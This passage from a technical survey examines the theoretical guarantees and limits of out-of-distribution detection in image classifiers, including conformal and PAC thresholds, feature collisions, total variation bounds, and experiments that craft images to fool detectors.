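- The average of S over OOD inputs is at most the sum, over all classes, of exp(−a_j²/2) plus the probability that an OOD feature vector lies at least a_j from its own mean.
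- The average of S over ID inputs exceeds its average over OOD inputs by at most a₁ + … + a_k.

The first bound shrinks to zero as the OOD cluster moves away from every class, so OOD inputs get low scores on average. The second bound implies that the gap between the average scores closes as the cluster approaches the classes. Neither bound limits the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts at a given threshold.

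The probability in the first bound depends on the number of features. With m features, an OOD feature vector typically lies about √m from its own mean, or 22.6 for 512 features. The probability is therefore close to 1 unless the OOD cluster's mean is more than about 45 from a class mean. If it is close to 1 for every class, the bound is about k, which is useless because S can never exceed k. In one of Morteza and Li's simulations with 512 features, the distance between the means was only 10.

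Their simulations still show a real effect of dimension. With the distance fixed at 10, FPR95 rose as the number of features grew from 100 to 1,000. Moving a cluster that far from a class mean adds 100 to the average squared distance. For ID inputs with m features, the squared distance has a standard deviation of √(2m), which is about 14 for 100 features and 45 for 1,000, so the same shift is harder to detect when there are more features. Adding classes also made detection worse.

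Morteza and Li prove that GEM is ideal "with respect to the feature space". If the encoder gives a chest X-ray and a tissue slide the same feature vector, the ideal detector accepts both or flags both. The proof assumes that the encoder gives them different vectors. It also assumes Gaussian features, an assumption that Sun and colleagues rejected when they tested it on trained features.

Even with good features, the ideal detector can do badly. It is ideal only in the sense that it thresholds the ID density, and OOD inputs may land where that density is high. On cropped photographs of scenes, with the CIFAR-100 classifier and a threshold accepting 95% of ID images, GEM accepted 98.3% of the OOD images, which is worse than flagging 5% of images at random. The energy score, computed from the same network, accepted only 35.3%, so the features did contain a usable difference that GEM's score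 missed.

### Limiting misses with unlabelled files

Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, limit misses without assuming any shape for the features. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a guarantee that holds with high probability and up to a small error.) They require a clean set of ID inputs and an unlabelled mixture in which a known share α is OOD. At any threshold, the share of the mixture that the detector accepts is a weighted average of the shares of ID and OOD inputs that it accepts. Rearranging gives

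miss rate = [accepted share of mixture − (1 − α) × accepted share of ID] / α.

Suppose that 10% of a hospital's incoming files are stray, and that a threshold accepts 80% of clean slides and 73% of all incoming files. The miss rate is then (0.73 − 0.9 × 0.8)/0.1, or 10%, which can be calculated without identifying any stray files. The method picks the lowest threshold whose estimated miss rate is at most a target q, because lower thresholds cause fewer false alarms.

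Dividing by α magnifies sampling errors. If the true accepted share of the mixture is 74% instead of 73%, the miss rate is 20%. The theorem therefore demands large samples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true miss rate is at most q + ε if each set contains more than

½ × ln[2/(1 − √(1 − δ))] × (1/ε)² × ((2 − α)/α)²

inputs. For α = 0.1 and ε = δ = 0.05, that is about 315,000 in each set. For α = 0.01, it is about 35 million.

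Like the conformal bound, this one holds for any score, but a poor score here leads to false alarms instead of misses. In *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories*, an extended version of the work, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on 200 classes of small photographs, treated 800 other classes as OOD, and used the maximum softmax probability as the score. With 5,263 images in each set, the detection rate came very close to the 95% target, although the theorem guarantees only about 56% at that sample size and α = 0.1. But false-alarm rates on this dataset and on handwritten digits were about 30% to 70%.

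The hospital also has to know α. An upper bound is enough if the score is "admissible", which means that no threshold accepts a larger share of OOD inputs than of ID inputs. GEM violates that condition on the scene photographs, since it accepted 98.3% of them and 95% of ID images. On six datasets of other kinds, overestimating α by up to one percentage point also raised the false-alarm rate by as much as 25 points.

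Data alone also cannot give a useful upper bound on α in general. If some stray files had the same scores as ordinary slides, the mixture would look the same as one with fewer stray files. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) obtains a bound by adding an assumption. Its estimate uses the expectation that about half of ID inputs should have conformal p-values above 0.5. If 10% of files are OOD and all of them have lower p-values, only 45% of all files will be above 0.5, and the shortfall gives the correct estimate of 10%. If half of the OOD files have p-values above 0.5, the total is back to 50% and the estimate is zero. The added assumption excludes this case unless a shortage of high p-values among ID inputs makes up for it. The bound on α therefore depends on an assumption about how many OOD inputs look ordinary, which is close to what the hospital wanted to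 find out.

Future OOD inputs must also come from the same distribution as those in the mixture, although their share may change. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for a survey of freshwater insects, where new samples contain the same unfamiliar species, but not when an adversary chooses inputs to evade detection.

Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, use the mixture to train a new detector. Their method, SAL, starts with a classifier trained on ID data. For each unlabelled input, it computes how the classifier's weights would change in a training step that treated the predicted label as correct. It subtracts the average change for ID training data from each of these vectors, then finds the direction in which the resulting vectors are largest overall. Inputs whose vectors extend far along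 this direction become candidate OOD inputs, and SAL trains a second classifier to separate them from the ID data.

Du and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the second classifier's error is close to the lowest that any classifier of its kind could achieve. The result requires that the first classifier can fit the ID data well and that the mixture differs enough from the ID data. As with GEM, the guarantee is relative, so even the best classifier of that kind may still be poor.

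On CIFAR-100, SAL reduced the average FPR95 to 1.9%, compared with 42.8% for the best method that used no mixture. But the mixture for each main test contained images from the same OOD dataset as the test. For example, SAL was trained with unlabelled images of house numbers before it was tested on detecting house numbers. The result supports using a hospital's past stray files to detect more of the same kind, but the theorem would not cover a new kind.

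### Assumptions and promises

| Result | What it assumes | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal threshold | New ID inputs are exchangeable with the held-back ones | A limit on the false-alarm rate, on average over held-back sets |
| Corrected conformal threshold | All ID inputs are independent draws from one distribution | A limit on the false-alarm rate for the set in use, with a stated confidence |
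| Benjamini–Hochberg with conformal p-values | ID test inputs are independent of each other and of the held-back inputs, and come from the same distribution | A limit on the expected share of false alarms among flagged inputs, on average over held-back sets |
| GEM as the ideal detector | Each class has Gaussian features with a shared covariance | The same decisions as a threshold on the density of ID features, with no limit on misses |
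| GEM's bounds | The same, and OOD features form one Gaussian cluster with that covariance | Limits on average scores, with no limit on misses |
| Threshold from a mixture | The OOD share is known, or has a known upper bound and the score is admissible; future OOD inputs resemble those in the mixture; samples are large | A limit on the miss rate, with a stated confidence, at whatever false-alarm rate results |
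| SAL | The mixture differs enough from the ID data; the ID data are easy to classify; future OOD inputs resemble those in the mixture; samples are large | An error close to that of the best detector of the chosen kind |

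## Why can no score recover what the encoder has discarded?

Two images with exactly the same feature vector form a collision. No detector that computes its score from that vector, including GEM, can tell them apart. If f(x) = f(x′), then d(f(x)) = d(f(x′)) for every function d. This holds whether d is the energy score, a Mahalanobis distance or a second neural network trained on millions of images, because d receives the same input in both cases. Liang and colleagues base their case against classifier-based detectors on this fact.

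For some detectors, f has to include more than the usual feature vector. If a detector combines distances from several layers, f(x) is the features from all those layers joined into one vector. ODIN alters the pixels before computing its score, so two images with the same z can get different scores. The argument then applies to images whose altered versions have the same logits. For GradPCA (Seleznova et al.), f(x) is the gradient of the network's output with respect to some of its weights, which is a much longer vector than z.

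The argument doesn't cover detectors that also use the original image to compute their score. An autoencoder, for example, is a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it, and the difference between the two can serve as a score. If a slide and an X-ray have the same z, the autoencoder reconstructs both as the same image. An image that matches the slide can't also match the X-ray, so the collision makes the X-ray easier to detect, as Liang and colleagues point out.

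If two inputs have the same feature vector z, every score computed from z is the same for both. Liang and colleagues also apply this argument to feature vectors that are almost equal, whatever the score, but it then holds only for scores that change little between the two vectors. Some scores magnify small differences. If a class's features have a standard deviation of only 0.01 in some direction, a feature vector that differs from the class mean by 0.05 in that direction may look identical to it on a plot, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is 25.

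### More images than feature vectors

Liang and colleagues argue that collisions, in which different images share a feature vector, must exist because there are more possible images than vectors. A ResNet-18 input has 150,528 values of 8 bits each, or 1,204,224 bits in all, and the feature vector has 512 values of 32 bits each, or 16,384 bits. There are therefore 2^1,204,224 possible images but at most 2^16,384 possible feature vectors. Nearly every possible image shares its vector with another, since at most 2^16,384 images can have a vector to themselves.

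If no pixel value in a tissue slide is at either end of its range, changing each value by at most one brightness step produces 3^150,528 versions, or about 2^238,581, all showing the same tissue. ResNet-18 can't give each version its own vector, so some must share one. These collisions do no harm, because the detector should accept every version.

A collision is harmful when an ID image and an OOD image share the same feature, and a counting argument can't prove that any such pair exists. For example, an encoder could map every possible tissue slide to 1 and every other image to 0. It would compress 1,204,224 bits into one, yet a detector that accepted only images mapped to 1 would never make a mistake. Seleznova and colleagues use this kind of encoder as the best case in their theory. Nobody knows how to build one for real images, but it exists as a mathematical function, so compression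 alone doesn't rule out perfect detection.

### Directions that a linear encoder ignores

In a second argument, Liang and colleagues construct collisions directly, starting with a linear encoder, z = Wx, where W is a fixed matrix of weights. Suppose an image has two pixels and the encoder adds them, so z = x₁ + x₂. The images (100, 100), (150, 50) and (200, 0) then all have the feature 200. They differ by multiples of (50, −50), which the encoder maps to zero.

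Adding any vector η from the null space of W leaves the features unchanged, because Wη = 0 and so W(x + η) = Wx. With 150,528 input values and 512 features, the null space has at least 150,016 dimensions. Liang and colleagues note that η can be large enough to turn a photograph into garbage without changing z. Limits on pixel values restrict the size of η, but usually leave plenty of room. A null space in the encoder removes differences from z as well as from the logits, whereas the null space of the last layer removes them only from the logits.

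For linear encoders, this argument can show that some collisions are harmful, which counting could not. Adding any null-space vector to a slide gives an image with the same feature vector, so at least one collision is harmful unless all of those images are also slides. The one-bit encoder above avoids this problem only because it isn't linear.

Real encoders aren't linear either. Many use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. If a change to an image is too small to switch any ReLU on or off, the network acts like a linear encoder plus a constant, and the null-space argument applies. But a change that small may only produce another version of the same slide. For larger changes, Liang and colleagues suggest repeating the construction layer by layer, but this doesn't prove that the result will be OOD.

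No such proof could cover all nonlinear encoders. Suppose an encoder's only feature is the distance from an image to the nearest possible slide, measured as the sum of absolute pixel differences. This feature is zero for every slide and positive for everything else, so no slide collides with an OOD image. A large enough ReLU network could compute this distance exactly, although the network would be far too big to build.

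*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) applies the null-space idea to encoders that respond mainly to the differences between classes. If an OOD input differs from an ID input only in directions that don't separate the classes, the encoder gives them almost equal feature vectors. The paper then bounds how far, on average, the nearest-neighbour scores of ID inputs would have to move to match the distribution of OOD scores. Even a tiny distance may be enough for detection, though. If every slide scores 1.000 and every X-ray scores 0.999, a threshold between them makes no errors. A limit on detection therefore needs a measure that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

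### A limit that holds for every score

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same set of outcomes. For distributions P and Q,

TV(P, Q) = max over sets A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

For some continuous distributions, "max" should strictly be "supremum". The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if some set contains all of one distribution's probability and none of the other's. When the outcomes can be listed, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities under the two distributions.

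Let P be the distribution of ID images and Q the distribution of OOD images, and let P_z and Q_z be the distributions of their feature vectors. Choose any score and any threshold, and let A be the set of feature vectors that score below the threshold. The detector flags an input exactly when its feature vector is in A, so its detection rate is Q_z(A) and its false-alarm rate is P_z(A). Therefore

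detection rate − false-alarm rate = Q_z(A) − P_z(A) ≤ TV(P_z, Q_z).

The distance between the feature distributions can't exceed the distance between the image distributions. For any set A of feature vectors, let B be the set of images that the encoder maps into A. An ID image has its feature vector in A exactly when the image is in B, so P_z(A) = P(B), and likewise Q_z(A) = Q(B). Hence

|Q_z(A) − P_z(A)| = |Q(B) − P(B)| ≤ TV(P, Q).

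This is true for every A, so TV(P_z, Q_z) ≤ TV(P, Q). The inequality can be strict because, for each group of images that share a feature vector, B contains either the whole group or none of it. If the set of images that best separates P from Q contains only part of such a group, no choice of A makes B equal to that set.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, argue that CIFAR-10 images and photographs of house numbers probably come from distributions with no images in common, though they acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption. If it is correct, TV(P, Q) is 1, which sets no limit on a detector that works from the pixels. Any overlap between the feature distributions then comes entirely from the encoder.

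The bound limits the usual measures of detection. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID images has a false-alarm rate of 5%, so its detection rate is at most 5% plus the total variation distance (TV). For AUROC, *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives the formula ½ + TV − TV²/2, which is the area under a curve where the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate plus TV, up to a maximum of 1. The paper presents this as the AUROC of the best possible detector, but for some pairs of distributions the best detector falls short of it. The best detector always reaches at least ½ + TV/2, because a two-valued score that is low for the set A with the largest difference and high for everything else achieves this.

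| TV between ID and OOD features | FPR95 is at least | Best possible AUROC is between |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 75% | 0.60 and 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.75 and 0.875 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 0.95 and 0.995 |
| 1 | 0% | 1 and 1 |

A detector gets the largest possible gap between its detection and false-alarm rates by flagging z whenever Q_z gives it a higher probability than P_z does. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath cite the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which shows that the ratio of the two probabilities is the best score at every false-alarm rate. Computing this ratio requires the OOD distribution, which a hospital doesn't have. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on Total Variation Estimation* (2026) trains a network to estimate the total variation distance between ID and OOD data and derives a score from it, but that training also uses OOD examples.

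We can also use the inequality to infer from a successful test how much the features retained. Seleznova and colleagues tested many detectors on a CIFAR-100 network whose encoder was pretrained on a large general dataset. A score based on kernel PCA, which finds the main patterns of variation in the training features, had an FPR95 of 0.12% on photographs of textures, meaning that it detected 99.88% of them with 5% false alarms. Apart from sampling error, the total variation distance between the two sets of features was therefore at least about 0.95, so the encoder can have mapped very few of the textures to the same features as CIFAR-100 images.

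On one set of scene photographs, the same score had an FPR95 of 56%. The score may have missed a difference that was still in the features, so this result doesn't establish that the encoder had lost it. *Detecting OOD Samples via Optimal Transport Scoring Function* (2025) proves the narrower result that, for its own feature-based score, the gap between the average ID and OOD scores shrinks to zero as the total variation distance does.

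### Two encoders of the same length

A small example shows the difference between the length of a feature vector and the information in it. Suppose each input has two values. The ID inputs are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the OOD inputs are (1, 5) and (−1, 5), each with probability ½ within its distribution. The total variation distance between the two input distributions is 1, since the second value always identifies the OOD inputs.

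The encoder z = x₁ keeps only the first value. For both ID and OOD inputs, z is 1 or −1 with equal probability, so the total variation distance between the two feature distributions is 0. For any score computed from z and any threshold, the detection rate therefore equals the false-alarm rate, and AUROC is 0.5.

The encoder z = x₁ + 0.5x₂ also produces a single number. The ID features are still 1 and −1, but the OOD features are now 3.5 and 1.5. A detector that uses −z as its score and flags inputs with scores below −1.25 makes no errors, so its AUROC is 1.

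A linear encoder causes a harmful collision exactly when its null space contains the difference between an ID input and an OOD input. Both encoders are linear and reduce two values to one, so each has a one-dimensional null space. The null space of z = x₁ consists of the multiples of (0, 1), which include (0, 5), the difference between (1, 5) and (1, 0). The null space of z = x₁ + 0.5x₂ consists of the multiples of (1, −2), and none of these is the difference between an ID input and one of these OOD inputs.

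But if the OOD inputs are (3, −4) and (−3, 4) instead, the two encoders' results swap.

| OOD inputs | Features from z = x₁ | Best AUROC | Features from z = x₁ + 0.5x₂ | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5), (−1, 5) | 1, −1 | 0.5 | 3.5, 1.5 | 1 |
| (3, −4), (−3, 4) | 3, −3 | 1 | 1, −1 | 0.5 |

Collisions can also affect only some of the OOD inputs. Suppose the encoder is z = x₁ and the OOD inputs are (1, 5) and (3, 5), each equally likely. Half of the OOD inputs then have the feature 1, which half of the ID inputs also have. A detector that flags only the feature 3 catches half of the OOD inputs with no false alarms. If it also flags the feature 1, it catches all of the OOD inputs but also flags half of the ID inputs. Either way, the detection rate exceeds the false alarm rate by 50 percentage points, which equals the total variation distance of 0.5. The best AUROC is 0.875, the highest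 value that the formula allows.

For any two distributions, some encoder with a single feature keeps the whole distance between them. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) uses such an encoder, the output of an ideal classifier for telling the two distributions apart. But that classifier is specific to one pair, and a hospital would need an encoder that worked for OOD distributions nobody had specified.

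### Collisions can exist without being common

Liang and colleagues try to show that harmful collisions are nearly certain to exist. They assume that each OOD image is equally likely to map to any of ResNet-18's 2^16,384 possible feature vectors, independently of the other images. Since there are vastly more OOD images than vectors, the probability that they cover every vector is almost exactly 1. They call this a worst-case analysis and conclude only that it "could be true" that OOD images cover almost the whole feature space.

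A trained encoder doesn't scatter images in this way. In ResNet-18, each feature is an average of ReLU outputs, so it can't be negative. Under the assumption of Liang and colleagues, a vector with no negative values would turn up only about once in 2^512 images, but every image has one. OOD images therefore leave almost all of the feature space empty. They might still cover the part that ID images occupy, but the estimate is no evidence that they do.

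Even if the assumption were true, collisions would be very unlikely to occur by chance. Liang and colleagues put the size of ImageNet at 14 million images, which can occupy at most 14 million feature vectors. A random OOD image would have about a 1 in 2^16,360 chance of landing on one of them. Almost certainly, every ImageNet picture would collide with some OOD image, but nobody would come across such an image without searching for it. An attacker can search for one, though, and Liang and colleagues designed an algorithm that does. In ordinary use, a detector accepts whole regions of feature space rather than isolated vectors, so its miss rate depends on how often OOD images land in those regions, which can't be determined from the counting argument.

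Natural images also make up a tiny part of all possible images, and a short vector might be enough to tell them apart. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) estimates that ImageNet has an intrinsic dimension between 26 and 43, which is roughly the number of variables needed to describe how its images differ. Each image has 150,528 pixel values. Such estimates depend on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the radius around a point roughly doubles the number of neighbours if the data lie along a line, and quadruples it if they lie on a surface. *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (2024) describes a common method that estimates this growth rate from the distances between each image and its 20 nearest neighbours.

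If all the ID and OOD images of interest lay on a smooth, bounded shape with 43 dimensions, 512 features would be more than enough to tell them apart. By a theorem of Hassler Whitney, almost any linear encoder with at least 87 features would give every image on the shape a different vector. The encoder's null space would still be large, but it wouldn't contain the difference between any two of those images.

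Real images lie only approximately on a low-dimensional shape, because small changes in brightness spread each photograph slightly in every direction. Random noise doesn't lie on such a shape at all. Training also doesn't choose an encoder at random, and it may favour encoders that discard exactly the differences a detector needs.

A network can reduce long inputs to vectors of fixed length without giving any two inputs exactly the same vector. For example, *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability 1, a standard language model with random starting weights gives every possible prompt (a sequence of words and word fragments) a different vector, and that this remains true after any finite number of training steps.

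Nikolaou and colleagues take two prompts and treat the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the model's weights. The function is so smooth that it must be zero either for all weights or only for a set of weights with zero volume. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different vectors. Random starting weights therefore have no chance of falling in the zero-volume set, and training steps can't concentrate them there. The number of prompts up to the maximum length is finite, so the result holds for all of them at once. Billions of comparisons on six language models also found no two prompts with the same vector.

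The theorem doesn't contradict the pigeonhole principle, because it treats features as real numbers, of which there are infinitely many. Nikolaou and colleagues note that rounding to a limited set of values can create collisions. Activation functions that aren't smooth can too, so the theorem doesn't cover ResNet-18, which uses ReLU. Even distinct vectors can be too close for a practical score to separate.

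A network can also map different inputs to the same output without reducing the number of values. For example, a layer that applies ReLU to x₁, x₂ and −x₁ − x₂ turns two values into three, but it maps both (3, −1) and (3, −2) to (3, 0, 0). *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (2020) proves that a ReLU layer without added constants needs at least twice as many outputs as input values to keep all inputs distinct. An output of zero gives little information about the input x, so a layer with n input values needs at least n positive outputs at x. Those outputs are all zero at −x, so the layer needs another n. For two input values, applying ReLU to x₁, −x₁, x₂ and −x₂ keeps all inputs distinct with the minimum of four outputs.

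The layer can need fewer outputs if its inputs are restricted. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are never negative, ReLU leaves them unchanged, so two outputs are enough. *Injectivity of ReLU layers* (Haider, Ehler and Balazs, 2024) analyses how the loss of information depends on the weights, the added constants and the possible inputs. The length of the feature vector therefore doesn't determine whether ID and OOD inputs collide.

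### What a guarantee has to assume

Liang and colleagues are right that the way these detectors work doesn't guarantee detection of all OOD inputs, but the two encoders above give a better reason than counting does. Every ID input in that example has x₂ = 0, so both encoders give (1, 0) the feature 1 and (−1, 0) the feature −1, and they have the same false-alarm rate for any score and threshold. No amount of ID data could distinguish them, even though one allows perfect detection of (1, 5) and (−1, 5) and the other makes it impossible. A proof that used only the ID features would have to apply to both encoders, so it couldn't guarantee detection of those inputs.

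A guarantee therefore needs an assumption that links the encoder to the OOD inputs. One such assumption is that every OOD feature vector is at least a known distance from every possible ID feature vector. Garov and Chaudhuri consider a minimum separation between images, but that isn't enough by itself. For example, the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 5) are 5 apart, but the encoder z = x₁ gives them the same feature.

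A detector that uses the complete input still needs assumptions, because its score also gives different inputs the same value. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that if this happens among ID inputs with more than zero probability, the score does no better than chance against some OOD distribution. In their example, ID points come from a two-dimensional Gaussian centred on the origin, and the score is the log of the true density, which depends only on distance from the origin. They create an OOD distribution by moving each point onto a diagonal line without changing that distance. This leaves the distribution of scores unchanged, so AUROC is 0.5. A rule that flagged points on the line would catch every OOD point and almost never flag an ID one.

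This result is limited because every point on the line has positive ID density. If an OOD distribution contains only inputs that the ID distribution can't produce, the true ID density is zero for all of them and so separates them perfectly from ID inputs. But no detector has the true density of real images, and a detector that uses only z can still miss such inputs if the encoder maps them to the same z as ID images.

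Seleznova and colleagues give conditions on the features for spectral detectors, which measure how much of a feature vector lies outside the space spanned by the ID features. Such a detector can detect OOD inputs only if some of their features lie outside that space. If they do, the theorem gives a one-sided certificate. When the features are the two input values from the example, the ID inputs span the horizontal axis. The theorem certifies (1, 5) as OOD because it has a component outside that axis, but it can't certify (4, 0), which is also OOD but lies on the axis. With the single feature z = x₁ + 0.5x₂, the ID features span the number line, so the theorem can't certify any input, even though a threshold on z separates (1, 5) and (−1, 5) from the ID inputs without error.

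## Have such collisions been found in trained networks?

In 2020 Liang and colleagues searched for collisions in trained image classifiers. They took a picture unrelated to a classifier's task and adjusted it until its feature vector closely matched that of a real ID image. They bounded the change to keep the picture OOD, so that an adjusted X-ray, for example, would still look like an X-ray.

### Matching the features of real images

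The main test used 1,000 ImageNet pictures from 200 classes and two networks trained on ImageNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. For each picture and network, Liang and colleagues made three matches, one from a chest X-ray, one from a lung CT scan and one from random noise. They measured the mismatch as the average difference between the two feature vectors, divided by the largest value in the ID vector. Most mismatches were below 0.1%.

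They repeated the test on three specialised classifiers, all with an accuracy above 95%.

| Classifier | ID images matched | Unrelated images |
|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans, four classes | 968 | A photograph of a retina; noise |
| Lung CT scans, with or without COVID-19 | 400 | A chest X-ray; noise |
| Traffic signs | 12,630 | Noise |

Most mismatches were again below 0.1% for the lung scans and traffic signs, and the retinal scans also had close matches. The retinal photograph is the most realistic of these OOD images. Liang and colleagues chose it because a clinic may use both retinal photographs and cross-sectional scans, so one could plausibly end up in a system meant for the other.

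These are near-collisions, and the measure may make them look closer than they are. Suppose the largest of 512 features is 5 and the average difference is 0.005, which counts as 0.1%. For a feature with a value of 0.5, the same difference is 1%, and the straight-line distance between the two vectors is at least 0.11. A score that magnifies small differences might still separate them. *Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two inputs reach a model as different values, however close, some function of those values tells them apart.

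Liang and colleagues then tested whether the maximum softmax probability could separate the adjusted images from the ImageNet pictures. Its AUROC was 0.500 with both networks for images made from noise, and between 0.633 and 0.651 for those made from X-rays and CT scans. The paper describes all these results as close to 0.5, but with 1,000 images on each side, chance alone would rarely move AUROC by more than about 0.03. The detector therefore did better than chance on the medical images, though still poorly. A minority of poor matches could explain this. If 28% of the adjusted X-rays scored below every ImageNet picture and the rest matched theirs perfectly, the AUROC would be 0.64.

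### Features, logits or only the score

The paper also tested detectors on classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Its summary again describes the AUROCs as close to 0.5, although they range from 0.179 to 0.604. Liang and colleagues matched different things across the tests.

| What they matched | Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Classifier trained with artificial OOD images | 0.501, 0.576 |
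| Features | Mahalanobis score from several layers | 0.467, 0.604 |
| Features | The same score with an ODIN-like adjustment of the image | 0.179, 0.377 |
| Logits | ODIN | 0.500 |
| Logits | Outlier Exposure, which trains the classifier on a collection of OOD images | 0.500 |
| Logits | Six networks combined | 0.500 |
| Logits | JEM, a classifier that also models how likely each image is (three scores) | 0.203, 0.513, 0.559 |
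| Score only | Mahalanobis score | 0.500 |
| Score only | Gram method, which compares correlations between features | 0.500 |

Only the tests that matched features bear on whether the encoder has lost information. Images with the same logits can still have different feature vectors, and matching only the final score establishes even less. For example, a detector that scored images by their average brightness would give many X-rays the same score as some tissue slide, even though other details in the images would distinguish them. The results for the Gram method and the second Mahalanobis test therefore show that someone can deceive those detectors, but not whether the features contained a usable difference. The same is true of the paper's tests on Glow, a generative model of faces.

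The AUROC of 0.179 has a different cause. This version of the Mahalanobis detector alters each image before scoring it. Liang and colleagues had matched the features of the original images, but the features no longer matched after the alteration. The detector then usually scored the OOD images as more familiar than real CIFAR-10 images. Reversing its score would have given an AUROC of 0.821, so its scores still differed substantially between the two sets of images.

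JEM's score, with an AUROC of 0.203, is a similar case. It measures how sharply the modelled likelihood changes as the pixels change, so two images with the same logits can have different scores. An AUROC that is low because the score ranks images in the wrong order is not evidence of lost information. Liang and colleagues object that reversing the score would ruin it on ordinary OOD images. They are right that this would make a bad detector, but it doesn't show that information was lost.

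The search also worked less well against JEM when Liang and colleagues started from noise, because many of the matching images came to look like CIFAR-10 pictures and so were no longer OOD. A different starting picture produced jumbles of distorted object parts instead. The search failed completely against one detector, Certified Certain Uncertainty, which models the density of the images themselves.

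These experiments establish that near-collisions exist in the networks tested, which the counting argument could not do. They do not isolate compression as the cause, because every classifier tested compresses its input and there is no uncompressed one for comparison.

### Evidence from other networks

Whether an adjusted image is OOD depends on what people see in it, and Liang and colleagues relied on their own inspection. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) had volunteers judge the images instead. They turned noise into images that matched a natural picture at a chosen stage of a network, then asked the volunteers to sort them into 16 categories. Images matched at early stages stayed fairly recognisable. For images matched at the latest stages of all ten vision networks, the volunteers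 did little better than guessing, although the networks still recognised the images as well as the originals.

This pattern also appeared in networks trained without class labels and in two networks trained to recognise spoken words. Changes to training or architecture made the matches more recognisable, but never as recognisable as natural images. Feather and colleagues found that when people couldn't recognise an image made for one network, other networks tended to fail on it too, so much of what a network discards is specific to that network.

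Combining networks might remove some harmful collisions. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that images matched to a single network's late-stage features are unrecognisable, but finds that matching several networks at once can produce natural-looking, recognisable images. The images in Liang and colleagues' six-network test still looked like noise, but that test matched only ten logits per network, or 60 numbers in all, which is a much weaker requirement than matching the features of every network.

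The networks in the 2020 experiments were convolutional. In *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) found near-collisions in the vision transformers of CLIP and ImageBind, two models that place images and text in a shared feature space. They gave one photograph almost the same features as a completely different one by making changes too small for people to notice, and ImageBind then put both in the same class. Their examples pair ordinary photographs, so they don't test OOD detection directly, but they make it unlikely that switching to a transformer would solve the problem.

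Exact collisions can arise even before the encoder. Most image systems first resize a picture, and shrinking it is a linear operation (apart from rounding) with a null space, like the linear encoder z = Wx. Cakiroglu and colleagues used this null space to build pairs of images that have different correct answers but become identical, bit for bit, after resizing. Their construction worked for 17 of the 20 preprocessing set-ups they examined, all used with models that process images and text, and provably could not work for the other three. No detector that receives only the resized image can separate such a pair, even if it uses every pixel.

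### A counterexample is not an error rate

One accepted OOD image refutes the claim that a detector flags all of them, but it doesn't show how many OOD images the detector would miss in a year. According to Cakiroglu and colleagues, if a share κ of image pairs collide exactly, the best possible accuracy on all the pairs is 1 − κ/2. A detector could therefore reach at most 99% accuracy if 2% of pairs collide, and at most 50% if they all do. In the matching experiments, researchers built every OOD image to collide, so the results don't measure κ for images that reach a detector by accident.

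Liang and colleagues sometimes overlook the difference between creating collisions deliberately and encountering them in ordinary use. After the traffic-sign test, they advised drivers to disable any vision-based autopilot until someone solved the problem. The test justifies concern about people who deliberately disguise images, but it doesn't measure how often collisions would occur among the images a car's camera records on ordinary roads. Measuring that would require a sample of those images.

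How often collisions occur naturally hardly matters if someone is trying to deceive the detector. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, altered OOD images to raise the detector's score. Under the largest changes they allowed, four common scores on a CIFAR-10 classifier, including the maximum probability and the energy score, had average AUROCs of 0.03 to 0.06. They also tested a defence on three of the four scores. Scoring several noisy copies of each image raised those averages to between 0.51 and 0.54, still close to chance.

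An AUROC of 0.03 means that the altered images scored higher than nearly all real CIFAR-10 images, whereas an image that collided with a real one would get the same score. A detector that also flagged suspiciously high scores could have caught many of the altered images, though a careful attacker would aim for an ordinary score. The result therefore shows that the scores are easy to manipulate, but not that the encoder has lost any information.

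Training can help against such changes. In *HALO*, Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) trained a classifier to withstand both OOD images altered to pass as familiar and ID images altered to cause false alarms. Its average AUROC was 7.07 percentage points higher than the next best method's on altered images and 3.15 points higher on unaltered ones. The gain on altered images is an average, measured against particular attacks, and a stronger attack might still succeed.

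Some robustness benchmarks instead test whether a detector flags ID images altered to make the classifier give the wrong label. An altered photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so it isn't an OOD image. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, judged all 16 detectors they tested inadequate at this task, though two based on Mahalanobis distance partly succeeded. For one kind of alteration on an ImageNet network, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC above 0.999, while the energy score had 0.001. The features clearly distinguished altered images from unaltered ones, but the energy score ranked them in the wrong order.

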